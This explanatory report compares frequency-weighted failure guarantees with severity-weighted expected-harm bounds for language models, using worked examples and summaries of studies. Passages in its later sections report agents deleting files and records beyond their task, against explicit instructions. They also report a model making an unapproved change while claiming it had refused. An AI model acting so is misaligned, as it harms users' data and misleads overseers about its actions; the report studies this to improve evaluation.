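# Severity-weighted and frequency-weighted guarantees against AI failures

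## What does a statistical guarantee about an AI system promise?

A statistical guarantee about an AI system is an upper limit on how often the system fails, together with a degree of confidence that the limit holds. Engineers use such guarantees when they cannot test everything. A large language model, the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, accepts any text, so its developers test it on a sample of requests and infer how it will do on the rest. Pollsters use the same statistics, but chatbot developers have a harder job for two reasons. Pollsters know the population they are sampling, while nobody has a list of everything people might ask a chatbot. A chatbot's errors also vary greatly in severity, from a wrong date in a quiz answer to working instructions for making a poison gas.

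Software engineers faced a milder version of this problem in the 1980s. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, noted that nobody can check every combination of inputs to a real program. They thought a supplier should instead claim, at a stated confidence level, that the program has at least a 0.995 probability of running for 1,000 hours of processor time without a failure "in a probabilistically defined environment". They defined the environment by a list of inputs with the relative frequency of each, which they called the operational profile. Testers pick test cases in proportion to those frequencies. If customers later use the program for something else, the 0.995 figure no longer applies, even though the code hasn't changed.

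### The parts of a guarantee

A statistical guarantee about an AI system has five parts: a set of possible requests, a measure over them, a test for failure, a limit and a confidence level. Only the limit and the confidence level are numbers, and a reader learns very little from them without the other three parts.

A statistical guarantee covers a set of requests, so somebody has to decide what counts as one request. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) counts whole tasks instead of single messages. People often send several connected messages toward one goal, and how the model handles each message depends on the earlier ones.

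A guarantee holds only relative to its reference measure, the rule that sets how much each request counts when averaging failures into one number. The usual measure, P, weights each request in proportion to how often it occurs in use. This report calls a guarantee based on P frequency-weighted. Musa and Ackerman call P the operational profile.

The test for failure returns yes or no. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a black box, which could be a blacklist of forbidden words, a trained classifier, or human moderators. These would often disagree. Traditional software has a specification it can violate, but a language model has none, so Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues present their reliability figures as conditional on one definition of failure and one way of scoring it.

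Put together, the standard form is:

**With confidence 1 − δ, the failure probability p of a random request from P is at most ε.**

p depends on both which request arrives and what the model answers, since a language model usually picks its words partly at random and can refuse a request nine times and comply on the tenth. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that one fixed request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability; p is the average of these probabilities over P. The randomness in the answers matters a lot. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. When they took only the model's most favoured answer, 1.6 percent of the requests got a harmful reply. When they sampled 10,000 random answers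 to each request, 74 percent got at least one. Nazeri and colleagues consider only this second kind of chance. Their guarantee covers one fixed prompt, so it needs no probability distribution over requests, but it doesn't apply to any other prompt.

The confidence level accounts for bad luck in testing. A tester may draw a sample with fewer failures than the system's true rate would normally produce, and so set the limit on the failure rate too low. A confidence of 1 − δ means that the procedure yields a true limit in at least that share of test campaigns. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that covers a million miles without its test driver stepping in, so its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. If the true rate were exactly one in a million and failures were independent, the vehicle would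 still have about a 37 percent chance of covering a million miles without a failure. The tester can therefore claim that limit with about 63 percent confidence. For 99 percent confidence, the limit has to be several times higher.

δ does not cover the possibility that P is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues add that human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous vehicles once they get used to them, in which case the million test miles would no longer reflect real driving conditions. More test miles under the old conditions would shrink δ but would not reduce this error. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, as nearly everyone in the field must at some point.

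### One request or a billion

"The probability of a failure" can mean p, the chance that a single request goes wrong, or the chance that anything goes wrong over the whole life of a service, and people confuse the two. If a service handles N independent requests, all of them go well with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Take a failure probability of one in a million, which sounds excellent.

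| Requests (N) | Expected failures (N × p) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.995% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | effectively 100% |

If each request independently has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of no failures in a billion requests is about e^−1000, a decimal point followed by 434 zeros and then a 5. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, so a billion messages took under ten hours. The service has grown since, and OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). For even a 99 percent chance of no failures in a billion requests, a developer would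 need a failure rate of around one in a hundred billion.

The expected number of failures and the probability of at least one are easy to confuse because they are nearly equal when both are small. Angell and colleagues confuse them in a footnote about a million requests, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. They approximate 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the probability of at least one harmful output, as nε, which is 1. The expected number of harmful outputs is 1, but the probability of at least one is 63 percent, by the same calculation that gave 63 percent confidence after a million clean miles.

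The formula assumes that failures are independent, which may not hold in real traffic. If a trick for getting past a model's safeguards spreads on a forum, failures arrive in bursts. The average number of failures per day can stay at N × p while the chance of a day with no failures goes up, because the failures are concentrated on fewer days. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to tasks that each start in a fresh session, which excludes agents (systems that act over many steps, with memory and tools). Requests also differ in risk, so Jones and colleagues give each one its own elicitation probability. For requests with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the chance of at least one bad output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N). Even with these complications, a service of this size will have a failure on most days unless failures are extremely clustered, so what matters is the consequences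 of those failures.

### Harm, severity and expected harm

Harm, in what follows, is a loss that somebody suffers in the world because of a system's output, such as lost money, an injury or a death. Severity is how large the harm is. To do arithmetic with severity one needs a severity weight, a number w that puts the harm of a failure into a common unit. Expected harm is then the average harm per request, which means probability times severity, summed over all cases:

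**expected harm = the sum, over all requests x, of P(x) × p(x) × w(x)**

Here P(x) is how often request x occurs, p(x) is the chance that the system fails on it, and w(x) is the harm that failure would cause. If every w(x) is 1, the sum is the plain failure probability.

To illustrate the weights, suppose a service handles a million requests a day and fails on one in a thousand, whatever the subject. Ten of the requests are questions about drug doses. An ordinary failure causes 1 unit of harm, and a failure on a dose question causes 100,000. The ordinary requests produce about 1,000 failures a day, or 1,000 units of harm. The dose questions produce a failure only about once in a hundred days, but their harm also averages 1,000 units a day. Ten requests in a million therefore carry half the expected harm, and a sample of a few thousand requests would most likely contain none of them.

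Engineers have long known that reliability and safety can differ in this way. Musa and Ackerman advised sorting failures into severity classes, since some matter more than others. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a reliable system that is unsafe because its rare failures are catastrophic, and a safe one that is unreliable because it fails constantly but always harmlessly.

Severity is harder to judge than failure, though. A moderator can often decide from the text alone whether an answer breaks a rule, but whether the answer harms anyone depends on who reads it and what they do next. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish specifications about inputs and outputs from specifications about inputs and outcomes. Specifications about outcomes need a world model, which describes how a system's outputs affect the world. They also call harm a vague predicate, meaning that in edge cases people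 dispute whether anyone was harmed.

### Choosing what counts

A guarantee can also use the severity-weighted measure, Q, which weights each request by its frequency times the harm a failure on it would do. A limit on failures under Q amounts to a limit on expected harm. P has the advantage that a company can measure it from its logs, whereas somebody has to make up the harm weights for Q. But P is not neutral, because it gives equally frequent requests the same weight however much harm a failure on them would do.

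The mix of requests in usage logs keeps changing. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) found in *How People Use ChatGPT* that messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent of use. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reported OpenAI figures showing that work fell from 51.6 to 32.2 percent of consumer requests. The two series do not match exactly, but both show a shift away from work of more than fifteen percentage points. Suppose, for illustration, that a model fails on one work request in 1,000 and on one other request in 100,000. Its failure probability is about 0.00052 when work makes up 51.6 percent of requests and about 0.00033 when work makes up 32.2 percent. A guarantee of "at most 0.0004" would therefore have been false at the first share but true at the second, even though the model had not changed.

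Frequency also depends on whose use is counted, and each choice gives a different p. A vendor may want the average over all its traffic, but Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a Python developer cares about reliability in Python. Counting messages gives the heaviest users the most weight, while counting people weights each user equally.

A guarantee that isn't based on usage data still requires a choice of measure, meaning how much weight each input gets. Spreading weight evenly over all possible texts would put almost all of it on gibberish. A benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, usually gives every question the same weight, so whoever picked the questions also picked the measure, perhaps without noticing. Hostile testing also involves a measure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team, a group that tries to provoke bad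 behaviour, as a process for generating inputs, and considers how likely that process is to produce one that causes a catastrophe. That probability is useful, but it applies to the red team's inputs and may be far from the rate of catastrophes in ordinary use.

Every guarantee needs a measure, except a proof that covers every input. Dalrymple and colleagues include such proofs among the guarantees they hope for, and they exist for narrow software. They look unlikely for a chatbot, because the probability of a harmful answer is rarely exactly zero even after careful training, as Nazeri and colleagues observe.

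P also involves a value judgement, which is easy to miss. Under P, a failure on a dinner recipe counts the same as a failure on a drug dose if the two requests are equally common. An engineer who reports a frequency-weighted limit has set every severity weight to 1. That may be right if nobody can defend other weights, or if the failures are much alike. Should a guarantee about an AI system weight requests by frequency alone, or by frequency times the harm a failure would do? If harm is the better standard, does using it remove the need to specify what the system must not do, or does someone now have to specify which consequences are bad, and how bad?

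## When does a bound on failures disagree with a bound on expected harm?

A bound on failures and a bound on expected harm can rank two models in opposite orders. This happens when the model that fails less often overall fails much more often on the few requests where a failure is very harmful. In *RADE*, a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) describe an assistant that rewrites a meeting note and later has to decide whether to carry out an action on a customer's account. If it gets the note wrong, the user fixes a sentence. If it gets the account request wrong, it may do something that nobody authorised. A single accuracy figure for both errors doesn't show this difference in harm.

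Gutjahr (1995), in *Optimal test distributions for software failure cost estimation*, proposed measuring a program's unreliability by the expected cost of its failures in normal use.

### Turning expected harm into a failure probability

Expected harm is the sum, over all requests, of P(x) × p(x) × w(x). Suppose for now that the severity weight w(x) depends only on the request, so that every failure on request x does the same harm. The average weight over ordinary traffic is then:

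**E_P[w] = the sum, over all requests x, of P(x) × w(x)**

This mean weight is the average harm per request from a system that fails every time. It depends on the traffic and the weights but not on the model, so it is the same for every model that serves the same users. Getting from expected harm to a failure probability takes three steps.

1. Divide each product P(x) × w(x) by the mean weight and call the result Q(x). These numbers are never negative and add up to 1, so Q is a proper probability measure over requests.
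2. Since P(x) × w(x) equals E_P[w] × Q(x), put the latter into the formula. Expected harm becomes the sum of E_P[w] × Q(x) × p(x).
3. E_P[w] does not depend on x, so it comes out of the sum. What remains, the sum of Q(x) × p(x), is the chance of failure on a random request from Q.

The result is an identity:

**expected harm = E_P[w] × (failure probability under Q), where Q(x) = P(x) × w(x) / E_P[w]**

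So a bound on expected harm is a bound on the failure probability under a different distribution, Q, multiplied by the mean weight E_P[w]. If testers show with confidence 1 − δ that the failure probability under Q is at most ε, and they know E_P[w], then expected harm is at most ε × E_P[w] with the same confidence. To keep expected harm below a target, a developer needs a failure probability under Q below that target divided by E_P[w].

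The mean weight is the average harm per request if the system failed on every request, and the failure probability under Q is the share of that harm that the system allows.

Statisticians do the same thing when they correct a sample that contains too many cases of one kind. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) proves that if you sample from one distribution and weight each error by the ratio of a second distribution's probability to the first's, you get on average the error under the second distribution. The paper also points out that giving an example a weight is like adding copies of it. Q is therefore like a usage log in which each request appears w(x) times. A drug-dose question with a weight of 100,000 appears 100,000 times, and a recipe with a weight of 1 appears once.

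The simplest case is a classifier that answers yes or no, such as a screening test for a disease. Missing an illness does more harm than raising a false alarm. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) describes computing accuracy with sick patients weighted in proportion to the harm of a miss and healthy patients in proportion to the harm of a false alarm. The classifier with the highest weighted accuracy then causes the least total harm. A screening test needs only two weights, but a chatbot needs a separate, justified weight for every kind of request.

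### Failing less often and doing more harm

Suppose a service gets three kinds of request: everyday ones, such as recipes and emails; sensitive ones, such as payments; and critical ones, where a bad answer could kill people. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Request | Frequency | Harm of one failure | Harm at stake (frequency × harm) | Share of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | about 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 8.3% |
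| Sensitive | 10⁻³ | 10³ | 1 | 8.3% |
| Critical | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁸ | 10 | 83% |
| All | 1 | | 12 | 100% |

The mean weight is 12. Critical requests make up one in ten million requests under P and 83 percent under Q.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on everyday requests | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate on sensitive requests | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failure rate on critical requests | 0.1% | 10% |
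| Failure probability under P | 1% | 0.1% |
| Failure probability under Q | 0.25% | 8.4% |
| Expected harm per request | 0.03 | 1.0 |

Model 2 fails a tenth as often as Model 1 but does 33 times as much harm. Each of the three kinds of request adds about 0.01 units per request to Model 1's harm. Nearly all of Model 2's harm comes from critical requests, which add 10⁻⁷ × 10% × 10⁸ = 1 unit per request, while everything else adds 0.002.

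A regulator who looked only at failure probability would choose the wrong model here. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certificate for AI regulation in which the developer shows before release that the failure probability over a stated domain of use stays below a limit. With a limit of 0.5 percent over all traffic, Model 2 would get the certificate and Model 1 wouldn't. Model 2 would fail if the regulator treated critical requests as a separate domain, but deciding which requests are critical already requires a judgement about severity.

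As with the dose questions earlier, a random test sample would probably miss the critical requests. Even a sample of a million requests has about a 90 percent chance of containing none. Ten billion requests would include about 1,000 critical ones, of which Model 1 would fail on about one and Model 2 on about a hundred.

The ranking depends on the weights, but the weight of 100 million for a critical failure would have to be about 55 times too high for the ranking to change. The two models do equal harm when that weight is about 1.8 million units, and below that Model 2 is the safer choice by both standards. People who disagree about a weight by a factor of ten could therefore still agree on which model to use, although they would disagree about how much harm it does.

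### What a failure limit implies about harm

Suppose a tester knows the traffic and the weights in the example, and knows that a model's failure probability is exactly 0.1 percent, but doesn't know which requests it fails on. If it fails only on everyday requests, expected harm is 0.001 per request. At the other extreme, it fails on all critical requests, which make up only a ten-thousandth of its failures, and on practically all sensitive ones. Expected harm is then 11 per request, so the tester knows expected harm only to within a factor of 11,000.

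A model with a failure probability of 1 percent could also cause an expected harm of about 11 per request. Critical and sensitive requests make up only about 0.1 percent of traffic, so the extra failures must occur on everyday requests, where they do little harm. A developer could therefore cut failures tenfold and reduce the worst possible expected harm by less than a tenth of a percent.

To keep expected harm below Model 1's level of 0.03 with a failure limit alone, the developer would have to allow no more than three failures in ten billion requests. Any looser limit could allow too many failures on critical requests, which cause 100 million units of harm each. In general, expected harm can be as high as the failure probability times the largest weight, if enough requests have that weight.

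A bound on expected harm also limits how often a model fails, and this implication is much stronger than the reverse. Every failure in the example causes at least 1 unit of harm, so a model whose expected harm is at most 0.03 can't fail on more than 3 percent of requests. That limit is loose, and users might be unhappy with a service that got 3 percent of their emails wrong, but it is still meaningful.

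### When the two standards agree

If every failure does the same harm, all the weights are equal and Q equals P. Expected harm is then the failure probability times a constant. Failures may do nearly equal harm in a narrow product such as a spelling corrector.

The standards also agree when weights differ but failures are spread evenly over severities. A model that failed on 1 percent of everyday, sensitive and critical requests alike would have a failure probability of 1 percent under both P and Q, and an expected harm of 0.12. The general relation is:

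**expected harm = E_P[w] × (failure probability under P) + the covariance of w and p under P**

The covariance measures whether the failure probability p(x) and the weight w(x) rise and fall together. It is zero when failures are unrelated to severity, positive when a model fails more often where failures are more severe, and negative when it fails less often there.

Leaving out the covariance and multiplying the two averages gives 12 × 1% = 0.12 for Model 1, which is four times too high. For Model 2 it gives 12 × 0.1% = 0.012, which is more than 80 times too low.

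This mistake is easy to make because risk formulas often multiply averages. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) borrows one from banking and approximates the expected harm of an AI agent as the probability of a harmful action, times the severity of the harm, times its "blast radius", or how far it spreads. The paper warns about wrong-way risk, a banking term for factors that get worse together. For example, a capable attacker can do more damage and can also delete the logs and act faster than the people trying to repair it, so the chance of recovery falls as the damage grows. Model 2 has the same problem because it fails most often where failure does the most harm.

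If one model fails less often than another on every kind of request, both standards must rank it ahead, whatever the weights, even if they give different numbers. They can disagree on the ranking only when one model does better on common requests and worse on dangerous ones. There is some reason to expect real models to fail unevenly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) describes models with almost identical error rates but different proportions of severe errors, and *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that dangerous errors were concentrated in a small subset of medical questions.

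Many published safety scores use neither P nor a deliberately chosen Q. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) compares benchmark categories with how often they come up in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Category | Frequency in WildChat | Failures per million requests at a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 5 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 14 |
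| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 79 |
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 593 |

A benchmark that averages these four categories equally implicitly assigns severity weights. Since Q(x) is proportional to P(x) × w(x), equal shares of Q mean that the weights are inversely proportional to frequency. The benchmark therefore treats a failure on self-harm as about 119 times as serious as one on sexual content. That ratio might be reasonable, but it follows from the frequencies and nobody chose it. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* derives the same relation for two classes, where weighting them equally assumes that errors on the rarer class are more serious, in proportion to its rarity.

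*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes multiplying each category's failure rate by its real-world frequency. This removes the accidental weights and gives a fair estimate of how many failures people will encounter, but it also treats all failures as equally severe.

### When harm depends on the answer

Failures on the same request can do different amounts of harm. A chatbot that breaks its rules when asked about poisons might give a vague hint or a full recipe. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) used a model to grade responses on a four-level scale of harmfulness, from negligible to high. Its newer training method, which rewards a model for giving as much help as it safely can, made failures rarer and milder. If each failure's weight depended only on the request, the drop in severity would not show up, because a hint and a recipe would count as equal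 failures.

The output alone doesn't determine the harm either. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) write the human rating of an output y as r(y), which leaves out the request. But they note that a sentence with a toxicity score of 0.85 could be very toxic in a workplace conversation and acceptable in a historical study. So harm needs to be a function h(x, y) of both the request x and the output y.

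The identity survives this change if w(x) becomes the worst harm that any output could do in reply to x. Divide the actual harm by the worst harm and the result, h(x, y) / w(x), is a number between 0 and 1. A harmless answer scores 0 and the worst possible answer scores 1. The same three steps as before then give:

**expected harm = E_P[w] × (the average of h(x, y) / w(x), with x from Q and y from the model)**

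A score now replaces the yes-or-no test for failure, and statisticians can put confidence limits on the average of a score between 0 and 1 much as they do on a failure rate. A tester with only yes-or-no judgements can still use the earlier formula by counting every failure as a 1. The resulting bound on expected harm is valid if outputs that pass the test do no harm, but it is too high.

Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, shows how much harm can vary between attempts at the same task. Khurdi gave AI agents 20 office tasks, such as handling support cases and IT changes, and repeated each task 8 to 32 times, each time from a fresh copy of the database. Software compared the database before and after each run. A wrong action within the agent's authority counted as a failure without damage, while an irreversible change outside its task counted as damage and got a severity grade. On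 one task, the open model Mistral Small did no damage in 4 of 16 runs. In 9 runs it deleted a record it should have left alone, graded high severity, and in 3 it altered a record in place, graded medium. If a high-severity failure is the worst possible and scores 1, and a medium one does a tenth as much harm, the average score is 0.58. Counting every damaging run as 1 gives 0.75.

Khurdi also found that one family of models made a change that needed a committee's approval while writing in its reply that it had refused. Anyone who graded only the text would have scored those runs as safe. For agents, y has to include what the system did as well as what it wrote.

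The weight could instead be the average harm of the failures a model actually makes on a request. The original identity then holds exactly with yes-or-no failures, but this weight has two problems that the worst-case weight avoids. It depends on the model, so each model gets its own Q, and the failure probabilities of two models under their own Qs are not comparable. To set the weight, a tester would also need to have seen the model fail on each kind of request, and a model may fail on critical requests only once in a thousand attempts.

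Abbas and colleagues calculate expected harm without weighting each request by how dangerous it is. They sort failures into classes by what went wrong, such as a mistaken refund, multiply each class's probability per request by the loss it causes, and add up the results. The sum doesn't identify which requests testers should try, however, and Abbas and colleagues use it only for losses that people can price. They put separate limits on the probability of severe harms.

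### Refusals

A refusal may count as a failure but do no harm. Chen and colleagues assign every refusal zero harm, and note that a system could then meet any harm limit by never answering. Meeting a harm limit alone is therefore no evidence that a system is useful, and neither is meeting a failure limit if refusals don't count as failures.

Refusals can also be the easiest way to cut expected harm. If Model 2 recognised critical requests and refused them all, its expected harm would fall from 1.0 to 0.002 per request, well below Model 1's. Its failure probability under P would change by at most one in ten million, even if every refusal counted as a failure, so the improvement would be almost undetectable in the ordinary failure rate.

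All this assumes that refusals are harmless, which is doubtful for critical requests. A parent whose child has swallowed some pills may need an answer quickly. If refusing a critical request did just 1 percent of the worst possible harm, Model 2's expected harm after the change would be about 0.1, more than three times Model 1's. The severity scale therefore has to include refusals.

### Ordinary requests with terrible answers

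Worst-case weights are useful when only a few requests can lead to terrible outcomes. That is roughly true of a chatbot that only writes text for a careful reader, but not of an agent that can delete files, because almost any of its tasks could end badly.

In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* described such a case. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files from Dropbox. No sensible tester would have classed the request as dangerous.

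Model 1 does 0.03 units of harm per request. If it also had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing 100 million units of harm on each everyday request, its expected harm would rise by 0.1, more than quadrupling. A tester who had given everyday requests a weight of 1 would have counted the new failures as adding only a billionth of a unit.

The worst-case weight counts this harm in full, but it does so by giving everyday requests the same weight as critical ones. If the worst output for every request does 100 million units of harm, every weight is 10⁸, so the mean weight is also 10⁸ and Q is identical to P. Critical requests fall from 83 percent of Q to one in ten million, and the tester has no reason to look at them more closely than at requests for recipes. To show that expected harm is below 0.03, the tester now has to show that the average score is below three in ten billion, the same figure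 that a plain failure limit required.

The identity is still true in this case, but it no longer helps, because w(x) measures how bad an answer could be and not how likely a bad answer is. Suppose one everyday request in a thousand goes to an agent that could do 100 million units of damage. Those requests would make up 99.99 percent of Q, even if the agent almost never did anything wrong. Testers would spend nearly all their effort on them and would again miss a model's failures on the critical questions.

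*Error Limiting Reductions Between Classification Tasks*, an older machine learning paper, proves a bound with a similar weakness. It shows how to turn a yes-or-no classifier into a program that chooses among several labels, where each wrong choice has its own penalty. If the classifier's error rate is at most ε, the expected penalty is at most 2ε times the expected sum of the penalties for all possible labels. That sum includes labels the program hardly ever chooses, so one label with an extremely large penalty makes the bound loose.

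Trying a request once is also unlikely to reveal a rare terrible answer. In Khurdi's tests, no task led to damage on every run. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, made the unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs, so a single run would have missed the problem 84 percent of the time. Repeating a request shows how much its answers vary, which can't be learned by trying more requests once each.

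Developers can lower the weights by limiting what a system can do. An agent that can only read files can't delete them, so its worst-case weight on a page-numbering request is small, and Q again concentrates on requests where a failure could do serious harm. Backups help in a similar way. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* multiplies the size of a harm by the chance that nobody detects and repairs it in time. Baude's deleted notes were in Dropbox, so the deletion caused only a fright and some wasted time.

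It is hard to set a worst-case weight without knowing what a system really can do. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in just over 100 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten recovery tasks went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild a test copy containing 614 folders that were really pointers to the working files. While clearing out the copy, it followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which only some 7,300 were meant to go. It also destroyed the saved history that the developer would have needed to restore the contents. A worst-case weight based on the developer's instructions would have counted only the loss of a test copy.

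## Do real models differ in how badly they fail, apart from how often?

In the last section's invented example, Model 2 failed a tenth as often as Model 1 and did 33 times as much harm. Splitting expected harm into two factors shows why:

**expected harm = (failure probability under P) × (average harm per failure)**

Model 1 does 3 units of harm per failure and Model 2 does about 1,000. Several groups have tried to measure harm per failure in real models by grading how bad each failure is. The models do differ, but the clearest gaps are around threefold, far smaller than the gap between Model 1 and Model 2. Models that fail less often also usually fail less badly.

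### Models with the same error rate

In *ERRORQUAKE*, independent researcher Jason Wang tested 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 10,000 factual questions across eight subjects, including law, history and finance. The harder questions contain traps meant to elicit made-up answers. Other language models scored each answer from 0 to 4 in half-point steps. A trivial slip, such as a date that is off by one, scores 0.5, the wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an invented court case scores 4. Any score above 0 counts as an error, and by this strict standard the models' error rates ranged from 50 to 66 percent.

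Wang sums up the severity of a model's errors in one number, b, borrowed from seismology. Small earthquakes outnumber large ones in a fairly steady ratio, and Wang fits the same law to errors:

**log₁₀(number of errors scoring m or more) = a − b × m**

The constant a sets how many errors there are, and b sets how quickly their number falls as severity rises. If b is 1, the number of errors falls to a tenth with each point on the severity scale. If b is 0.655, it falls to just over a fifth, so a larger share of the errors are severe. How much this matters depends on how fast harm grows along the scale. If harm grew tenfold with each point, the few severe errors of a model with b below 1 would do more harm in total than its many minor ones.

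The 21 models form 210 pairs. When people did the scoring, 85 pairs had error rates within five percentage points of each other and values of b whose 95 percent confidence intervals did not overlap. When language models did the scoring, 31 pairs met both conditions. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which appear below with two other models. The figures come from the first 4,000 questions.

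| Model | Answers with any error | b | Errors scoring 2.5 or more, per million questions | Errors scoring 3 or more, per million questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 0.66 | 11,028 | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 1.12 | 18,291 | 4,260 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.7% | 1.00 | 25,000 | 9,750 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 59.2% | 1.05 | 10,755 | 3,252 |

DeepSeek and Ministral made the same number of errors scoring 3 or more, and Ministral made two-thirds more errors scoring 2.5 or more, even though DeepSeek's much lower b implies that it should make more severe errors. The slopes are hard to compare because Wang's method picks a separate starting point for each model. It fitted DeepSeek's slope to all of its errors, but Ministral's only to those scoring 2.5 or more. If both slopes start at 2.5, Wang's formula gives about 0.93 for DeepSeek and 1.12 for Ministral, which removes more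 than half of the gap.

The study's result on model size also depends on the starting point. Wang reports that larger models have heavier tails, based on a correlation of −0.56 between size and b across 14 dense models (those that use all their parameters for every word). If every slope starts at 1.5, the correlation becomes +0.84. Larger models do better on plain counts of errors. Dense models with 24 to 36 billion parameters made between 3,501 and 6,752 errors scoring 3 or more per million questions, while those with 3 to 9 billion made between 9,750 and 62,742.

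Counting severe errors directly avoids the trouble with slopes and gives better evidence that severity varies. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B have similar error rates and nearly the same b, but Llama made 39 errors scoring 3 or more in 4,000 questions and Qwen made 13. Wang made the same comparison for every pair of models with matching error rates. In 58 pairs, the counts differed by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of comparisons.

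Some of these differences may come from the graders. Wang checked 340 answers that language models had scored at 2 and judged that a third deserved 0 or 0.5. That share varied from 15 to 55 percent depending on which model had written the answers, and the graders were harsher on long-winded answers. If severe scores have the same problem, it could create an almost twofold gap between two equally good models (0.85 / 0.45 is about 1.9), but it could not easily create a threefold one.

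The data also contain an apparent reversal of the kind in the invented example, though much of it is probably due to the scoring. On the first 4,000 questions, Gemma-3-4B made errors in 38.7 percent of its answers and Llama-4-Maverick in 55.3 percent, but Gemma made about 20 times as many errors scoring 3 or more. However, the second grader often failed to return a score for small models, and Gemma is one of the smallest in the study. On the full 10,000 questions, Gemma's error rate was 55.8 percent, practically the same as Maverick's.

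### Averages and worst cases

Another way to look for hidden severity is to compare a model's average score with its score on its worst answers. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 models 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models graded each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The researchers combined the four grades into one risk score, which rises steeply as any grade approaches the maximum. Their main statistic is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which here is the average over the worst 5 percent of cases, or about 45 prompts.

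The figures published by Abhishek and colleagues do not support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in these worst cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro have almost the same average, 0.449 and 0.463, and their CVaRs, 3.78 and 3.50, differ by 8 percent. Any two models whose averages are within 8 percent of each other have CVaRs within 9 percent. The large gaps in CVaR are between models whose averages also differ. For example, DeepSeek-Chat's CVaR is more than three times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its average is eight times as high.

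They also describe a "decision flip" between gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-Chat, in which looking at the worst cases changes the choice of model. The two models rank seventh and eighth on both the average and CVaR, and the confidence interval for the difference between their CVaRs includes zero. Across all 11 models, switching from the average to CVaR only swaps second and third place.

So *SHARP* is better evidence that the average is a good guide to the worst cases, at least on prompts like these. But the prompts are all of one broad kind, and each model answered each prompt only once. A set of 901 prompts would also almost certainly miss a danger like Model 2's, which arose in one request in ten million.

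### Predicting severe errors from common ones

Severe errors are rare and minor ones are common, so predicting the severe errors from the minor ones would save a lot of testing. Seismologists similarly use small earthquakes to estimate how often large ones strike. Wang tested the idea on language models after publishing the criteria for success. He fitted b to each model's errors on the two easiest levels of question, extended the line, and predicted how many errors scoring 3 or more the model would make on the two hardest levels.

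The predictions failed both criteria. Wang had required a rank correlation of at least 0.75 between predicted and actual counts, but it was 0.44. Wang had also required 65 percent of the predictions to fall within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, but only 4 of the 21 did. The other 17 were all too low.

The slope b averaged 0.92 on easy questions and 0.96 on hard ones, so a change in slope doesn't explain the method's failure. The models made more errors of every severity on hard questions, and their results on easy questions gave no indication of how many more. In this report's terms, easy and hard questions are different reference measures, and the method assumed that a failure rate under one would carry over to the other.

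A developer who tried this with catastrophic failures would face a worse version of the same problem. Common slips could give a rough idea of which model is more likely to fail badly, but the estimated rate of catastrophes would probably be too low, by an unknown amount. Requests that could lead to a catastrophe may also differ from ordinary requests much more than hard trivia differs from easy trivia. Testers have to try dangerous requests to learn how often a model fails on them.

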